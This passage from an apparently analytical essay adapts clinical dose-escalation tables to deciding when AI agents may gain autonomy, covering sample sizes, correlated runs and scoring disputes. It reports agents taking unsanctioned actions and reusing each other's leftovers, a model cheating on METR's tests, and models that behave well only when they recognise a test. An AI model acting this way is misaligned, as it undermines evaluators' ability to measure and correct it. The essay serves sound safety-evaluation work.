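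Neither problem appears at a 30% target, because three patients give much more information about a 30% rate than about a 1% rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model has a 1% failure rate, a developer needs 299 clean trials to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. The chance that such a model passes every trial is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 0.0495, with 299 trials and just over 0.05 with 298.

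For much rarer harms, no table of counts will work. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests without harm can't halve the odds that it is the true rate. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence about any catastrophic harm that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular one is.

### A minimum number of runs

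The simplest fix is to forbid escalation until the developer has 299 clean runs, but this would often hold back good models. A model with a true event rate of 0.5%, half the target, would have a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without an event.

The developer could allow for bad luck by extending the test. The 95% upper bound also falls below 1% after one event in 473 runs or two in 628. But each bound assumes that the developer checks the results only once. If a model with a true rate of exactly 1% can pass at any of the three sample sizes, its probability of passing rises from 5.0% to 9.3%, and adding more checks would raise it further.

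*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an example in which a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs about 58 sessions to tell 85% reliability from 95%, while a fixed-sample test needs 184. The paper warns that neither test's guarantee holds if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use tests whose error rate holds no matter when the auditor stops. They compare their two stopping bounds, one for finding a failure and one for passing the system, with the bounds clinical trials use to declare a treatment effective or futile. Some of their audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. That is too few to show that a model's failure rate is below 1%, since a model that fails 1% of the time still produces 20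 clean runs 82% of the time.

### An asymmetric boundary

BOIN treats a wrong escalation and an unnecessary delay as equally bad. A developer who fears wrong escalation more needs a boundary that depends on the amount of evidence. Lowering λe is not enough, because an observed rate of 0 is below every positive boundary, however little evidence there is.

One way to do this is to set φ1 at 0.1%, which is clearly safe by this standard, and escalate only when the data are at least 20 times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%. Each clean run multiplies that ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each run with an unsanctioned action divides it by 10. The ratio reaches 20 after 332 runs if all are clean, 587 if one has an unsanctioned action, and 842 if two do.

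This is the simplest of the tests that Zhou and colleagues describe, applied to a single rate. The developer can check the results as often as it likes, and a model with a true rate of 1% or more still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20. Liu and Yuan's formula for unequal priors gives the same escalation boundary when "on target" has 20 times the prior probability of "too low".

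The guarantee covers one version of the model. A developer who fixes a failed model and tests it again gets another chance, of up to 5%, of passing a model that should fail. If ten successive versions all had a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 40%. The protocol should limit the number of retries or demand stronger evidence after each one. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system may be deployed, adds that for high-consequence risks, fixes should be verified by people who did not make them.

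### An informed prior

The closing rule needs a different prior. Beta(1, 69) puts half its weight on rates above 1%. With this prior, the probability that the rate is above 1% is 48.5% after three clean runs, so the level stays open. Two unsanctioned actions within the first 13 runs would close it.

This prior adds 68 imaginary clean runs to the uniform prior, which is a lot of credit for an untested model. The drafted table uses it only for closing a level, so the imaginary runs never count towards escalation. A developer with no earlier record to cite could use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses for the pass rates of individual test inputs. The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 80% after three clean runs, so the level would still stay open.

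With all three repairs and BOIN's usual de-escalation boundary, the table for a 1% target looks like this.

| Runs with the current version (n) | 50 | 100 | 200 | 350 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate if x is at most | never | never | never | 0 | 1 |
| Stay if x is | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 7 |
| De-escalate if x is at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Also close the level if x is at least | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

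The entry for 2 in 600 keeps the model where it is because the data are only 2.2 times as probable at a true rate of 0.1% as at 1%, well short of the required 20. Developers will probably object, since the observed rate is a third of the target.

The table also counts the tenth instance of a known fault the same as the first instance of a new one. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, count only new kinds of failure, reasoning that developers can fix or plan for the ones they have seen. After each run, their method updates an upper bound on the probability that the next run will show a new kind of failure. The developer may check the bound as often as they like and stop testing when it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, the bound was tighter than the standard estimate, even when that estimate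 was not adjusted for repeated checks. The drafted table could use the bound as a second condition, so that the developer escalates only if new kinds of failure have also become rare.

### Whether the runs are independent and comparable

All these calculations assume that one run doesn't affect another. In the AISI evaluation, one agent left behind accounts, files and instructions, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

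Runs that depend on each other provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the 122 runs came in groups of ten that shared an environment, with a correlation of 0.2 between runs in the same group. The standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which makes the sample equivalent to about 44 independent runs with four events. The entry at a 5% target is still "de-escalate", but the probability that the rate is above the target falls to 93%, so the level no longer closes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends sampling whole clusters when tasks share state. A developer could also erase everything an agent leaves behind before the next run starts, though that is difficult on the open internet.

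Repeating one task many times causes a similar problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found estimates of a model's failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. More samples of the same prompt would add little information about other prompts, so 350 runs of one task can't replace runs of many tasks.

Test runs also have to resemble real use. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages, where testers start an agent at each stage ten times and it always fails. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. From the 40 failures, they calculate a limit of 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.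 Both limits assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in deployment than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. Even at the "clearly safe" rate of 0.1%, a model would take about 1,000 unsanctioned actions in a million runs. The target therefore has to reflect how much harm one action can do and how many runs the next level will involve.

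### Agreeing on what counts

Unsanctioned actions have no published grading scale like the one for DLTs. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden methods, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

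| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement, although counting cheating as failure is its standard method.

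A few disputed runs can change the decision in an escalation table. Suppose 3 of 100 runs contain a clear unsanctioned action and reviewers disagree about three more. At a 5% target, the entry is "escalate" if none of the disputed runs count and "de-escalate" if all of them do. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, because the rule defines what counts as an event.

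Written criteria help, but they need testing. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applied an eight-part framework to ten documented AI incidents and variants of them to find where classification failed. It also found that current frameworks systematically miss incidents. For the drafted table, the developer could publish a scoring guide with worked examples and have two reviewers score each run without knowing the current count. Disputed runs would count as events until the reviewers resolve them, which guards against excusing a run because it blocks a release.

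### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a patient can't choose to have fewer side effects during a trial. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its test runs and behaves perfectly in them, but takes an unsanctioned action in 5% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.5%, which gives it a 19% chance of producing 332 clean runs. That result would be practically impossible if the model took unsanctioned actions in 5% of all runs.

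Running more tests doesn't solve this. Kaur notes that if a model follows one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal. Excluding runs in which the model mentions being tested would help only if the model mentioned it every time it recognized a test. Even then, if it recognized 90% of tests, the developer would need about 3,320 runs to keep 332.

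The measured rate can also be too high. AISI isn't sure when its agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that thinks real people are part of an exercise might do things in a test that it wouldn't do in ordinary use.

A falling count of faults can also be a bad sign. METR observed substantial awareness of the evaluation in GPT-5.6 Sol, but was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. An "escalate" entry should therefore depend on separate evidence that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

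### Steps that can be undone

The developer has to be able to carry out a "de-escalate" decision. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw internet access or limit the model to fewer customers. It can't recall weights it has published, so a table should never treat open release as one more level. Using training compute for the levels is also awkward, because a developer can go back to a smaller model, but the larger model's weights still exist and someone could steal them.

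AISI's response to its own incident is an example of de-escalation followed by re-escalation. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the runs and a review of how it designs evaluations. It announced on 1 October that it had made the changes and could resume most of the work. These conditions concern the safeguards, whereas a table based on counts would also have required a result, such as a set number of clean runs in the new environment, before AISI restored full access.

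### Table, threshold or safety case

A developer could use a single threshold instead. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a paper on agents that release software, requires a 95% success rate and 100 deployments with no policy violations before an agent reaches its highest level of autonomy. The figures below use only the violations rule and show how often a model would qualify at the first opportunity under that threshold, the repaired table, and the original BOIN table after three runs.

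| True rate of unsanctioned actions | BOIN at 1%: 3 clean runs | Threshold: 100 clean runs | Repaired table: 332 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.5% | 98.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 36.6% | 3.6% |
| 3% | 91.3% | 4.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 72.9% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The threshold mostly errs by letting through models at or slightly above the target, while the repaired table mostly errs by holding back models that are safe enough. A threshold of 332 clean runs would make the same errors as the repaired table at this point, so the table's advantage is in what happens after an event. A model with one violation in 100 runs fails the threshold, and the developer has to start again or argue for an exception. The repaired table's entry for the same result is "stay", and the model can still qualify with 587 runs if no further event occurs.

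Thresholds suit dangerous capabilities better than escalation tables do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each dangerous capability with a "limit eval", the hardest test that developers could run in practice, such as guiding an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model does well, Karnofsky argues, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly. One reproducible success is enough to justify that assumption, so a table that returned "stay" and called for more testing would be a mistake.

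A safety case can include evidence that a count leaves out. The repaired table, applied to the AISI runs, closes the level for Mythos 5, lowers it for GPT-5.6 Sol after one event in 35 runs, and leaves it unchanged for the other five models. Those five are still pooled, so each would need its own count. Reviewers of a safety case could consider that the filters were off, that some prompts were faulty and that the agents reused each other's work. They might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol's single run doesn't justify a restriction, and they might be right. They could also use the same facts to excuse Mythos 5's nine runs. Nobody knows how often reviewers get such judgments wrong, because there is no collection of safety cases for systems whose true rates are known.

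The three methods also differ in who could check them. Anyone with the run records could check a table or a threshold, as an auditor checks a trial. Checking the scoring would require the full transcripts. An outside expert checking a safety case would also need those transcripts, and would have to reassess the whole argument.

A developer could combine the table with a safety case by borrowing the ceiling rule for trial committees. Reviewers could hold a model back when the entry is "escalate", but not move it forward when the entry is "stay" or "de-escalate". They could therefore hold back a model they suspected of recognising its tests, but they couldn't use the faulty prompts to excuse Mythos 5. If they thought those runs were unfair, they would have to correct the prompts and rerun the tests.
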